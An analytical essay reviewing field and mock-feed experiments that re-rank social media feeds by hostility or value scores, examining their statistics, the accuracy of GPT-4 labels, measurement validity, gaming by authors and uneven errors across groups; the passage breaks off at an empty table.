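In their mock-feed experiment with 1,380 American partisans, Jia and colleagues tested whether re-ranking would work with the best labels they could make. The two researchers who rated the 405 political Facebook posts by hand agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.895. The table compares each group's hostility towards the other party, measured straight afterwards, with that of people who saw an engagement ranking:

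| What people saw | Difference in hostility (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No feed | −8.1 |
| Anti-democratic posts at the bottom | −5.0 |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | −3.2 |
| A balance of liberal and conservative posts | −1.0 |

In Jia and colleagues' experiment, a feed that put the newest posts first did as well as the down-ranked feed, and it needs no labels. The experiment is therefore better evidence that engagement ranking is harmful than that value scores help. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025), an audit of Twitter's ranking, also found that tweets chosen by the engagement algorithm made readers feel worse about the other party than tweets in chronological order did. People who saw no feed in Jia and colleagues' experiment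 were the least hostile, though their difference from the down-ranked group could be due to chance.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The researchers write that they corrected for making many comparisons, but their p-value for down-ranking, 0.02, matches the result of an uncorrected test. With 21 comparisons, it would not be significant after a standard correction. The result needed a replication, which the team provided after automating the labels.

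To automate them, the researchers turned the codebook into prompts for GPT-4. They refined the prompts on 205 of the posts and tested them on the other 200. The total scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the hand labels and differed from them by 1.2 points on average, on the scale from 8 to 24. A model that gave every post the minimum would have been off by at least 1.7 points, so GPT-4 did learn something from the text. Its results for single attitudes varied widely:

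| Attitude | Alpha between GPT-4 and the hand labels | Identical ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.73 | 90% |
| Biased evaluation of facts | 0.51 | 56% |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.32 | 97.5% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | −0.09 | 72.5% |

The last row probably reflects a problem with the hand labels as much as with GPT-4. The researchers rated 99% of the test posts 1 for undemocratic practices, although under the written rule, emotion or partisan name-calling is enough for a 2. Such cues must have been fairly common, because the researchers gave a 2 or 3 to about 27% of posts on average across the six most common attitudes. GPT-4 disagreed with them about undemocratic practices on 27.5% of posts. It seems to have followed the rule as written, while the researchers applied a narrower one.

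In the replication, 558 new participants each saw a feed ranked by engagement, a feed with posts down-ranked using hand labels, or one with posts down-ranked using GPT-4's labels. Compared with the engagement feed, hostility was 5.9 points lower with the hand labels and 5.5 points lower with GPT-4's. Both differences were statistically significant after correction.

These effects come from an unusually strong treatment. Every post in the mock feed was political, and participants were paid to read it and took the survey immediately afterward. In exploratory analyses, the slight drop in dislike of the other party appeared mainly among people weakly attached to their own. No feed changed support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election.

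### A week on X with more or less hostility

Piccardi and colleagues tested re-ranking based on the same eight attitudes in people's real X feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The final version was published in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts, a requirement that excluded about a quarter of the people screened. A browser extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then changed some of them for the next seven.

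The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group:

| | Less exposure | More exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in flagged posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the week | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Warmth reported within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
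| Anger reported within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness reported within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Changing exposure in both directions makes the evidence that exposure caused the effects much stronger. If the extension itself had made people friendlier, for example, both treatments should have raised warmth. The effects didn't differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans.

The size of the effects is much less certain, because both confidence intervals almost reach zero. Flagged posts normally made up 10.6% of what participants saw. The first treatment removed nearly ten posts in every hundred and the second added between two and three, yet their effects were about equal. The added posts matched the reader's politics, so each may have had a stronger effect than the flagged posts people normally saw. Chance could also explain much of the mismatch between the number of posts changed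 and the size of the effect. Either way, halving the number of hostile posts may not halve the effect.

The differences in anger and sadness were no longer significant when the researchers asked about emotions after the week was over. The surveys within the feed appeared close to where a flagged post had been, and people in the control group had often just seen that post, so these surveys partly measure the immediate reaction to it. The change in warmth was still detectable the next day, but nobody measured it after that.

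### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, run by Stray and colleagues, was larger and longer. Its extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. Participants took a survey when they joined, another in the week before the election and a third in the week before the inauguration. The team chose two of the five rankers itself and picked the other three through a competition among researchers:

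- **Uprank Bridging** orders posts and comments by the average of Perspective's bridging scores, apart from nuance.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** uses the same six scores and subtracts scores for nine negative attributes, such as insult and fearmongering.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that GPT-4o rated as ideologically surprising. One of the examples in its prompt is a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans.
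- **Diverse Approval** replaces posts about political and social issues with others that GPT-4o-mini expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- **Add News** inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, on topics similar to those already in the person's feed. The added posts make up at most 15% of the feed, and no classifier scores them for values.

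The table gives effects on survey answers in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers typically vary. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experience | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X | Minutes a day on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
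| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five rankers, the polarization index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines the thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 points from an average of about 40, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.06).

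Stray and colleagues compare these 1.5 points with the roughly two points in the X experiment, but the X figure, reported by Piccardi and colleagues, covers only warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 points also include cooling towards people's own party, which contributed about as much as the warming to the fall in the index. If the same is true of the thermometer, warmth towards the other party rose by less than one point. Liking one's own party less isn't obviously a benefit.

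The team also asked whether people had made meaningful connections or learned something useful on each platform, and whether they had seen things that affected them badly or were bad for the world. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be unpleasant and that these rankers may have displaced posts people valued. But Diverse Approval also replaced posts with ones from outside sources and had no significant effect on experience, so inserting unfamiliar posts is not enough to explain the fall.

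The team found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. The well-being estimate is precise enough to rule out average changes larger than about 0.04 standard deviations, but the estimate for news knowledge is much less precise. Even Add News, which its designers intended to inform people, did not raise news quiz scores. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

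### How firm the six-month results are

The team preregistered ten main outcomes, and three changed significantly: polarization, reported experience and time on the platforms. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result among ten. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The fall in polarization, at about 0.02, doesn't meet that standard. The worsening of experience does, at about 0.002, so the best-supported survey result is evidence against the rankers.

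The estimates for all five rankers were in the direction of less polarization, which Stray and colleagues find encouraging. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because every ranker was compared with the same control group. If that group became slightly more hostile by chance, all five rankers would look better. The differences between rankers are also too small to establish that any one works better than another.

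More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. The early losses can't have made the groups differ, because everyone kept an unchanged feed for at least two weeks. People later stopped answering at similar rates in every group, and a check on their backgrounds found no sign that particular kinds of people had left because of the rankers. But the losses did reduce the before-and-after comparison to about 5,000 people, because only 53% of the sample answered a follow-up survey.

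The researchers also report a single estimate of the effect for the two follow-up surveys combined. More people answered the one held before the election, when three of the rankers had been running for a month at most. An effect that appeared in October and faded by January could produce the same estimate. The researchers call their results sustainable, but they would need separate estimates for the two surveys to support that.

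About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The estimated effect on polarization was similar for Democrats (−0.026) and everyone else (−0.032), but other outcomes differed more. Reported experience worsened by 0.050 among Democrats and 0.015 among others, while people who weren't Democrats did worse on the news quiz than they would have with their ordinary feeds. A more conservative sample might therefore have produced different overall results. All three sets of experiments also took place in the United States, where most voters choose between two parties. A feeling thermometer for "the other party" doesn't transfer easily to a country with several major parties.

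### What it costs in time and likes

Platforms worry that people will leave if their feeds become less exciting. The mock feed used by Jia and colleagues can't show whether they would. Time spent did not differ significantly between feeds, but the paid participants had been asked to read 60 posts. Satisfaction is more informative here, and it was no lower with down-ranking. Democrats liked the down-ranked feed better than the engagement feed, while Republicans rated the two about the same.

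The first version of Piccardi and colleagues' paper reported no significant change in the time users spent on X or in their likes or reposts. The published version reported that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog adds that they reacted to a slightly larger share of the posts they did see. A platform whose advertising revenue depends on time spent loses money from this change, even if users react to a larger share of posts. Facebook's staff had seen a similar drop in engagement when they strongly demoted posts that users considered bad for the world.

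In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's six-month experiment, the rankers together cut desktop use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 on Reddit (about 11%), and raised it by 0.32 on X (about 11%). The percentages are this large because people averaged only a few minutes a day on each site. Stray and colleagues report these results in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* and write that they don't know why the platforms differ.

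The pooled figures are almost identical to those the paper gives for the two Perspective rankers alone, on all three platforms and for both time spent and the number of likes, comments and other actions. A simple average of the five rankers would give a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X, where Diverse Approval cut time by half a minute. There is therefore good evidence that some rankers raised use of X, particularly the one that demotes toxic posts, but not that re-ranking in general did.

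Longer use doesn't always mean people are satisfied. Someone may scroll further because the post they want is now in fortieth place. The extension also measured only desktop use, so it would have recorded a drop in use if people moved to their phones to get their old feed back. The small decline in reported experience is a reason to take both possibilities seriously.

Northwestern University (2026) reports that in an experiment on Bluesky, a diversified feed reduced people's exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. The engagement-based feed raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. People who used the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party.

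### The classifier or the category?

A ranker may fail because its classifier misses the posts it should find, or because those posts don't affect people as its designers hoped. Only Jia and colleagues' replication tested accuracy directly, and GPT-4's labels reduced hostility about as much as the hand labels did. A rank correlation of 0.75 with careful human labels may therefore be good enough for ranking political posts by hostility. But each group had fewer than 200 people, so the true effects could differ by several points.

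Comparing rankers provides evidence that the category matters. Both Perspective rankers promote the same six qualities, but the one that also demotes hostile posts had nearly three times the estimated effect on polarization. This fits the X experiment, where hostile posts alone were enough to change people's feelings. The gap between the two Perspective rankers could easily be due to chance, but if it is real, it suggests that a platform gains more by showing fewer insults than by showing more compassion. Another possible explanation is that the classifiers for the positive qualities may have been less accurate. The team had already dropped the score for nuance because it mostly measured comment length.

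Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. This may be because posts that both Democrats and Republicans like don't reduce polarization, or because the language model picked the wrong posts. Stray and colleagues did not systematically check whether the model could predict what members of both parties would like, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Labels from members of both parties on a few hundred of the inserted posts would help to decide.

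Re-ranking a feed by one category of post also changes what else people see. In the X experiment, moving hostile posts down removed nearly a third of the political posts people saw, so some of the warming could come from seeing less politics. Jia and colleagues' mock feed contained only political posts, so seeing less politics can't explain its results.

The Perspective rankers moved posts by about 30% of the length of the list on average, nearly as far as the third that a random shuffle would move them. They replaced most of the platform's own order, while the control group kept it. Adding a group with shuffled feeds would show how much of the effect comes from disrupting the engagement ranking, regardless of what the scores measure. Earlier experiments give some reason to think that disruption alone isn't enough, since putting Facebook and Instagram feeds in chronological order had no detectable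 effect on polarization.

Another Facebook experiment is harder to reconcile with the focus on hostility. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics, which also reduced the uncivil content they saw. They detected no change in polarization. The drop in incivility was a side effect, and may have been too small, or involved too little political hostility, to matter. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that any reduction in rude posts will make people like the other party more.

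Add News is the clearest evidence that a ranker can reduce polarization without value scores. It had the largest estimated effect on polarization, and its designers only had to choose trustworthy sources, which is much cheaper than labelling posts. It also had the largest negative effect on users' experience, so a classifier could still be worthwhile if it reduced polarization as much and harmed experience less. The ranker that demoted toxic posts is a candidate, since it had about the same effect on polarization and no significant effect on experience.

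### Would a whole platform see larger effects?

Stray and colleagues expect the effects to be larger than they measured if a platform adopted these rankers, for three reasons. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. People who become less polarized may also share less polarizing posts, which would improve their friends' feeds. And if constructive posts reached more people, politicians, journalists and other prominent users would have a reason to write them.

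The argument about phones is the most convincing. Participants averaged under nine minutes a day on the three sites on their computers, while half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so most of what they read stayed the same. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in a desktop browser and found a larger effect in a single week, as one would expect if diluting the treatment weakens it. But one cannot simply multiply the result by the share of reading that happens on phones, because the X experiment suggests that effects need not grow in proportion to the number of posts changed.

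The team cites research showing that less polarized people like and share less polarizing material. Its own experiment could test whether the rankers have this effect. The extension collected 1.2 million posts and comments by participants, but the team had not analysed the text when it announced its results. If people with re-ranked feeds wrote fewer hostile posts than the control group, at least the first step of the argument would hold.

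Re-ranking may or may not improve what prominent accounts post. A politician who loses reach by insulting opponents might start explaining policies instead, or might keep the insults and open with a personal story because the classifier scores those highly. In the experiments, nobody had a reason to tailor posts to the classifier, since the re-ranking reached too few people to affect anyone's audience. If millions of people saw re-ranked feeds, the classifier could become less accurate as accounts adapted to it, and the effect on polarization could shrink as a result.

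Assigning individuals to different rankers can't measure these effects, because participants' friends and the accounts they follow keep tailoring their posts to the old algorithm. A platform could instead randomly assign whole regions or communities to different rankers, change the feed on every device, and compare what people write as well as how they feel. It would need to run the test long enough for authors to notice which posts now reach an audience.

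## What a value score measures and what it stands in for

A user who increases the weight on caring may want a kinder feed, or more news of people looking after one another, but the ranking formula uses only a value score from 0 to 6. Several steps separate what the user wants from that score, and more separate the score from any benefit to the user. Each step substitutes something easier to observe or compute for something harder.

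### A chain of proxies

| Step | Proxy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From the value to a definition | The words "devotion to those they care about" stand in for caring | They leave out kindness to strangers |
| From the definition to an annotator's perception | A reader's rating stands in for a correct use of the definition | One reader counts neighbours and another doesn't |
| From the perception to a model's estimate | A predicted rating stands in for a reader's rating | The model gives a cheerful advertisement a 4 |
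| From the estimate to a position in the feed | A place near the top stands in for strong caring | A post with four weak values outranks one with strong caring |
| From the position to an effect on the reader | Showing the post stands in for doing the reader good | The reader scrolls past it or feels guilty |

Errors build up along the chain. Suppose each quantity has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, which would be high for this field, and the errors at different steps are independent. After five steps, the correlation between the value and the effect on the reader is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

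Most studies examine one or two steps, and different studies examine different values. The fine-tuned GPT-4o predicted the average reader's ratings of Schwartz values better than a single rater did, but that result applies only to the third row. The experiments on polarization tested the last row, but they ranked posts by hostility, bridging qualities or political balance rather than by values such as caring. Good results for one step and one value don't show that a feed ranked by caring benefits its readers.

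### Seven tests for one value

Social scientists call something like caring a construct, an abstraction that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this idea to computer systems. Its examples include a model that rates teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, and software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending and counts any new arrest within two years as a new offence. An arrest depends on the police as well as the defendant, so the software partly predicts where the police will look.

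Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability from construct validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, links reliability to random errors and validity to systematic ones. A model that always gives a particular advertisement a 4 for caring is reliable, but the 4 may still be wrong.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts, and researchers can test the caring score against each one. Face validity means the measure looks plausible to people who inspect it. The caring score does well here, since participants identified the feed ranked by caring in 90% of trials.

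Content validity requires the measure to cover every relevant aspect of the construct. The definition leaves concern for strangers to a separate value, universal concern, which is reasonable if users know about the division. A bigger problem is that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave GPT-4o the text, images and links in a post but no information about its author. They acknowledge that knowing who is posting can change how people read a post. For example, "Soup's on the step, don't get up" expresses little devotion by itself, but a good deal if the author is writing to a sick neighbour.

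To have convergent validity, a caring score should agree with other measures of caring. In *Whose Values?*, human raters gave caring an average of 2.55 on posts that GPT-4o had flagged for it and 1.24 on the rest. The raters and GPT-4o agreed in direction, but GPT-4o had given every flagged post at least a 4. Fine-tuning helped, but caring still had the largest gap between model and consensus of any value, at 1.03 points.

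Discriminant validity means that the score doesn't simply track something else. Chetvergov and colleagues found that language models often label universalism as benevolence. Caring could also be hard to separate from a cheerful tone. Researchers could check this with cheerful posts about the weather or a football result. These posts should score close to 0 for caring.

Predictive validity is whether the scores predict observable facts that should go with the construct. For example, posts that express caring might draw more offers of help in the replies. Hypothesis validity is whether the scores fit what researchers already believe about the construct, for instance that people who value caring follow accounts that express it more often. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the scores, including how authors respond and which groups the errors affect.

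On this evidence, a caring score can change the general character of a feed, but it is too crude to rank two similar posts.

### Hard cases

Some posts separate what a text expresses from what its author intends or its readers feel. These four are invented:

| Post | What the text expresses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A passer-by reports, without comment, that a dog has been on a chain in the snow for two days | Almost no devotion to anyone | Caring gets a 0, although many readers will feel concern and one may rescue the dog |
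| A businessman announces a large gift to a children's hospital and adds a link to his sales course | Some caring and much concern for his image | A user who asked for caring gets an advertisement |
| "So thoughtful of my landlord to put a card in with the eviction notice" | Mockery of false kindness | A model that takes the words literally gives a high score |
| A woman quotes the slur a man shouted at her on the number 9 bus, to warn other passengers | Concern for the other passengers | A model that responds mainly to the slur gives caring a 0 |

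The score for the dog post may be correct and still disappoint the user. If the user wanted posts that make people care, a label such as "would this post make you want to help someone?" would suit them better. Annotators could answer that question, though they would be reporting their own feelings rather than a property of the text.

The businessman's post also fits the definition, because the label doesn't record motives. The user could turn down the value "face" (public image), but this would also push down sincere posts by people who mention their own good deeds, such as the woman who drove her neighbours to hospital.

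With the landlord and bus posts, by contrast, the model would have misread the text. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which members of minority groups reported that platforms had treated their descriptions of racism as hate speech. A value ranking could repeat this mistake less visibly, because authors aren't told when a post scores low.

Posts that attack caring score 0, the same as posts that ignore it, so the scale is also a poor tool for monitoring a feed. If posts jeering at nurses replaced all the complaints about parking, the average caring score would stay the same, and a platform that watched only that average would miss the change.

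### What engagement measures instead

A value score with these faults could still be better than engagement. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) treats proxies as a special case of measurement models and gives the example of an employer who uses past salary to measure the quality of employees. By treating salary as a sign of quality, the employer would carry existing pay gaps between men and women into the next round of promotions. Engagement ranking rests on a similar assumption, that someone who replies to a post wants to see more like it.

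*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines how well X's ranking matches what people say they value. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a survey about their values and installed a browser extension that collected their For You and Following feeds. Using posts from accounts each person followed, the researchers estimated which values made X more likely to promote a post into the For You feed.

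The values expressed in posts from followed accounts matched people's own values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.302. A positive correlation is expected if the scores measure values at all, so this is some evidence of hypothesis validity. But the correlation between people's values and the values X amplified was −0.150 overall, −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. A preregistered replication found −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans. The mismatch is therefore well supported for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

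Participants had not noticed the mismatch. Their impressions of what X amplified had a small positive correlation with their values, 0.031 for Democrats and 0.162 for Republicans.

X's ranking amplified conservation values most (a coefficient of 0.133), led by rule conformity, societal security and tradition, followed by openness to change (0.034). It demoted self-enhancement (−0.036) and self-transcendence (−0.054), which includes caring. These results complicate the claim by Bernstein and colleagues that engagement ranking mainly reflects agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Those values belong to openness to change, which X amplified only about a quarter as strongly as conservation.

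The audit is better evidence about the direction of X's influence than about its size. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so the correlation of −0.150 would be the same if X had amplified and demoted every value ten times as strongly. The coefficients for individual values are small, with caring at −0.012 and rule conformity at 0.023.

### Why replies may be to blame

The researchers also recorded what participants did on X for 24 hours. The table shows how closely the values in the posts people acted on matched their own values, again as rank correlations:

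| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Replies | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but Twitter's published 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post could therefore get more posts like it, argue with those too, and get still more. Republicans may avoid this cycle because the posts they reply to are closer to their own values.

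The table shows that likes and reposts were far more common than replies and mostly went to posts that matched people's values. It doesn't support Stanford HAI's claim, in its summary of the audit, that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

The evidence about replies is also thin. The labelled data contained 961 actions by 149 people, so if 6.8% of those were replies, the result is based on about 65 replies. The audit was observational, and the researchers say the proposed mechanism still needs a causal test. X could run one by lowering the weight on replies for a random group of users and measuring which values then appear in their feeds.

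X has since made a similar change for all users. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, called the reply predictor the largest contributor to "ragebait". Bier added that in July 2026 the company had given predicted replies a 15-fold boost when the post came from a friend, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. The statement supports the researchers' explanation, although it is a company's account of its own product. Because of the change, the audit describes an older version of X's ranking.

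### Asking people what they want

Platforms could also ask users directly. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

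Users slightly preferred the tweets ranked by engagement overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement may therefore be a tolerable proxy for what people want from posts about football or cooking, but a bad one for politics, where the ranking strongly favoured angry tweets.

The researchers also built a third feed from the same tweets, ranking the ones users said they wanted at the top. It contained less anger and less hostility between the parties than the engagement feed. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and readers saw fewer tweets from that side. What people say they want can therefore be a poor proxy for a social aim such as less hostility between parties.

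In a further version, Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets that a user wanted equally by favoring the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without increasing the share from the user's own side. Ties must have been common, since users rated about 20 tweets with only three possible answers. The result is a good reason to combine the two sources, using users' answers to decide which posts are welcome and content labels to choose among them. However, the pool was tiny, and engagement ranking had selected about half of it.

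What people want and what they think is good for them can also differ. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want with ones based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

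The audit of X compared feeds with the values people hold in life, but those values are only a rough guide to the feed people would choose. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people set sliders for all 19 values, the correlation between the sliders and the same people's answers to the values questionnaire averaged 0.39. A feed that departs from people's values therefore isn't necessarily serving them badly.

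### The audit needs a classifier too

The audit scored posts using the personalised method from *Whose Values?*. Random errors in those scores would push the audit's correlations towards zero, so the real mismatch could be larger than the −0.150 correlation suggests.

Systematic errors are more worrying because they could create a mismatch between the audit's findings and what readers see. Suppose the classifier gives angry posts low scores for caring, even when the author is angry on behalf of a mistreated patient. If X promotes angry posts, the audit will find that X demotes caring, although readers might see plenty of caring in those posts.

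Personalisation could also inflate the match between people and the accounts they follow. Epstein and colleagues found that people tend to see some of their own values in posts. A classifier that learned this tendency would give higher achievement scores to everything an ambitious person follows, so the person would appear to match those accounts even if they had been chosen at random. This bias can't easily explain the negative figure for amplification, because that figure compares promoted posts with other posts from the same person's accounts.

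*Whose Values?* found that raters disagreed with the consensus about as much on posts from the For You feed as on posts from the Following feed. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests similar difficulty in both feeds, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias. A better check would be to have people rate a few hundred promoted and unpromoted posts by hand. Milli and colleagues had readers judge the tweets themselves, repeated the analysis with GPT-4 labels, and got broadly the same results. But their categories, such as anger and hostility, are probably easier to recognise than humility.

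### Writing for the classifier

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Value scores used to rank a feed would lose some reliability even if authors didn't change what they write. A post can rank high because it expresses a lot of caring or because the classifier overrates it, so overrated posts collect at the top of the feed.

Suppose that readers' average ratings of caring follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.3, and that the classifier's errors have the same spread. Then half the variation in the scores is error. A post with a score of 5 is 4 points above the mean, but its expected rating from readers is only 3, which is 2 points above the mean. A test on ordinary posts would not reveal this, because few of them score that high.

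Authors can make the problem worse by writing posts to raise their scores. A bakery could open each advertisement with "To everyone looking after someone today" and perhaps gain four points for caring. At 0.01 per point, that would add 0.04 to the ranking score, more than half of what the post about hospital lifts got from predicted likes and replies. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues have published their definitions and code, so if a platform adopted them unchanged, an advertiser could score twenty drafts with the same language model and post the one with the highest score.

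Rewriting a text can change the values that people see in it. Epstein and colleagues describe research by Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha in which language models rewrote constructive comments on homophobic and Islamophobic threads. Human annotators found more benevolence and universalism in the new versions and less of the conservation values. This suggests that an author can raise benevolence and universalism scores without becoming kinder, although nobody in that research was trying to game a ranking.

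Authors will probably try to game a value score. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to read. The article is a commentary, but YouTube's experience supports it, since clickbait thumbnails became more common while the site ranked videos by clicks. Posts that fish for replies are another example, and X now uses Grok to label them. These cases all involve engagement signals, and the experiments with value scores re-ranked too few feeds to show how much gaming a large platform would face.

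Adaptation also affects the audits. Milli and colleagues point out that users may already write posts to suit the engagement ranking, and that people tend to follow accounts the ranking has shown them. Posts from followed accounts are therefore not a neutral baseline, and a comparison with them may understate the algorithm's effect over the years.

Some adaptation to a score is harmless. If a politician drops insults only to reach more people, readers still see fewer insults, which is all the score was meant to achieve. Caring is different because readers want it to be sincere. Goodhart's law is therefore less of a threat to scores for wording that matters whatever the author's motive, such as slurs and name-calling, than to scores that stand in for an author's attitude.

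A platform could watch for gaming by regularly paying people to rate a random sample of the highest-scoring posts. If the scores hold steady while the human ratings fall, authors have probably learned to write for the classifier, or the language has changed since its training. Hiding the prompts would slow authors down but also stop outsiders from checking what the platform counts as caring.

### Errors that fall on particular groups

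Jacobs and Wallach warn that measurement errors don't always cancel out, because they can depend on who is being measured. They cite research on dating websites, where both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by larger amounts. Averaging thousands of profiles would not remove that error.

Researchers found a similar problem in toxicity labels in 2019. Classifiers trained on them were more likely to mark tweets in African American English as offensive, partly because annotators had misread the dialect. Later jury-learning research by Gordon and colleagues similarly found that the ordinary toxicity classifier performed worst for Black annotators. Modelling annotators individually helps readers whose judgements such a classifier doesn't reflect, but an author's post can still get a bad score if the jurors don't know the dialect.

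Value scores could go wrong in the same way. Friends may tease one another out of affection, and an annotator from elsewhere may see only rudeness. The published error figures for the Schwartz classifiers average over posts by all kinds of people, so they could hide larger errors on some groups' posts.

A small average error can have a large effect at the top of a feed. Suppose posts by two groups of users express equal amounts of caring, and accurate scores for each group would follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The classifier scores the first group's posts correctly and the second group's one point too low. If a post needs a score of 5 to reach the top, 2.3% of the first group's posts get there but only 0.4% of the second group's. If the second group writes a tenth of all posts, the average error across the feed is only 0.1 points, which would be considered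 an excellent validation result.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues raise the possibility that GPT-4o's labels overrepresent values that are prominent in Western countries, but note that this is hard to establish without objective labels to compare with. Researchers could still detect uneven errors by asking people who share an author's dialect or background to rate a sample of posts, then comparing the classifier's errors across groups of authors. If these raters see caring in posts that the classifier scores 0 for caring, the platform has found a problem.

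## Who chooses the categories and the weights

Even a classifier that worked equally well for every group of authors would leave open which values to score and how much each score should move a post. People who argue about a value-ranked feed may disagree about either of these, or about what a post expresses. Take an invented post in which a man urges his village to keep its all-male drumming parade:

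| Disagreement | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Which values belong on the list | One person wants a category for tradition, and another thinks platforms shouldn't score it at all | Agreement about what the feed is for |
| Whether a post expresses a value | One reader sees tradition in the post, and another sees only the exclusion of women | A clearer definition, or a separate score for each reader |
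| How much a value should count | Both readers see strong tradition, but one wants more such posts and the other wants fewer | Separate feeds, or a decision procedure that both accept |

Personalised value scores help only with the second disagreement, over how strongly a post expresses a value. Suppose a model correctly predicts that Clara and Dev would both give the post a 6 for tradition. If Clara's weight for tradition is 1 and Dev's is −1, the post gains six points in her feed and loses six in his. No single weight suits both of them in a shared feed, such as the default for new users. Even the weight for Clara's own feed can't be inferred from her score, which measures only how much tradition she sees in the post. She might notice tradition because it annoys her. Jury models have the same limit, since they let the designer choose whose reading of a post to predict, and a reading doesn't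 include a weight.

### How the list changes the weights

Alexandria's user studies suggest that the list of categories influences what people ask for. A long list may therefore not be harmless, even though users can leave the weight at 0 for any category they don't care about.

Kolluri and colleagues first interviewed 12 Americans. Each began with the values from one of the six published lists, without knowing a larger library existed, and then got all 78 values. Ten preferred the full library. Some said it let them be more precise or that its extra values were more concrete. But everyone used the full library second, when they already knew how the extension worked, so practice may explain part of the preference.

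The larger study randomly gave 44 people the full library and 213 people one of the six lists. All of them lived in the United States, and they had ten minutes to adjust their own X feeds. The table shows how many of the 44 turned a value up or down, and the mean weights in both conditions:

| Value | Turned up | Turned down | Mean weight, full library | Mean weight, single list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
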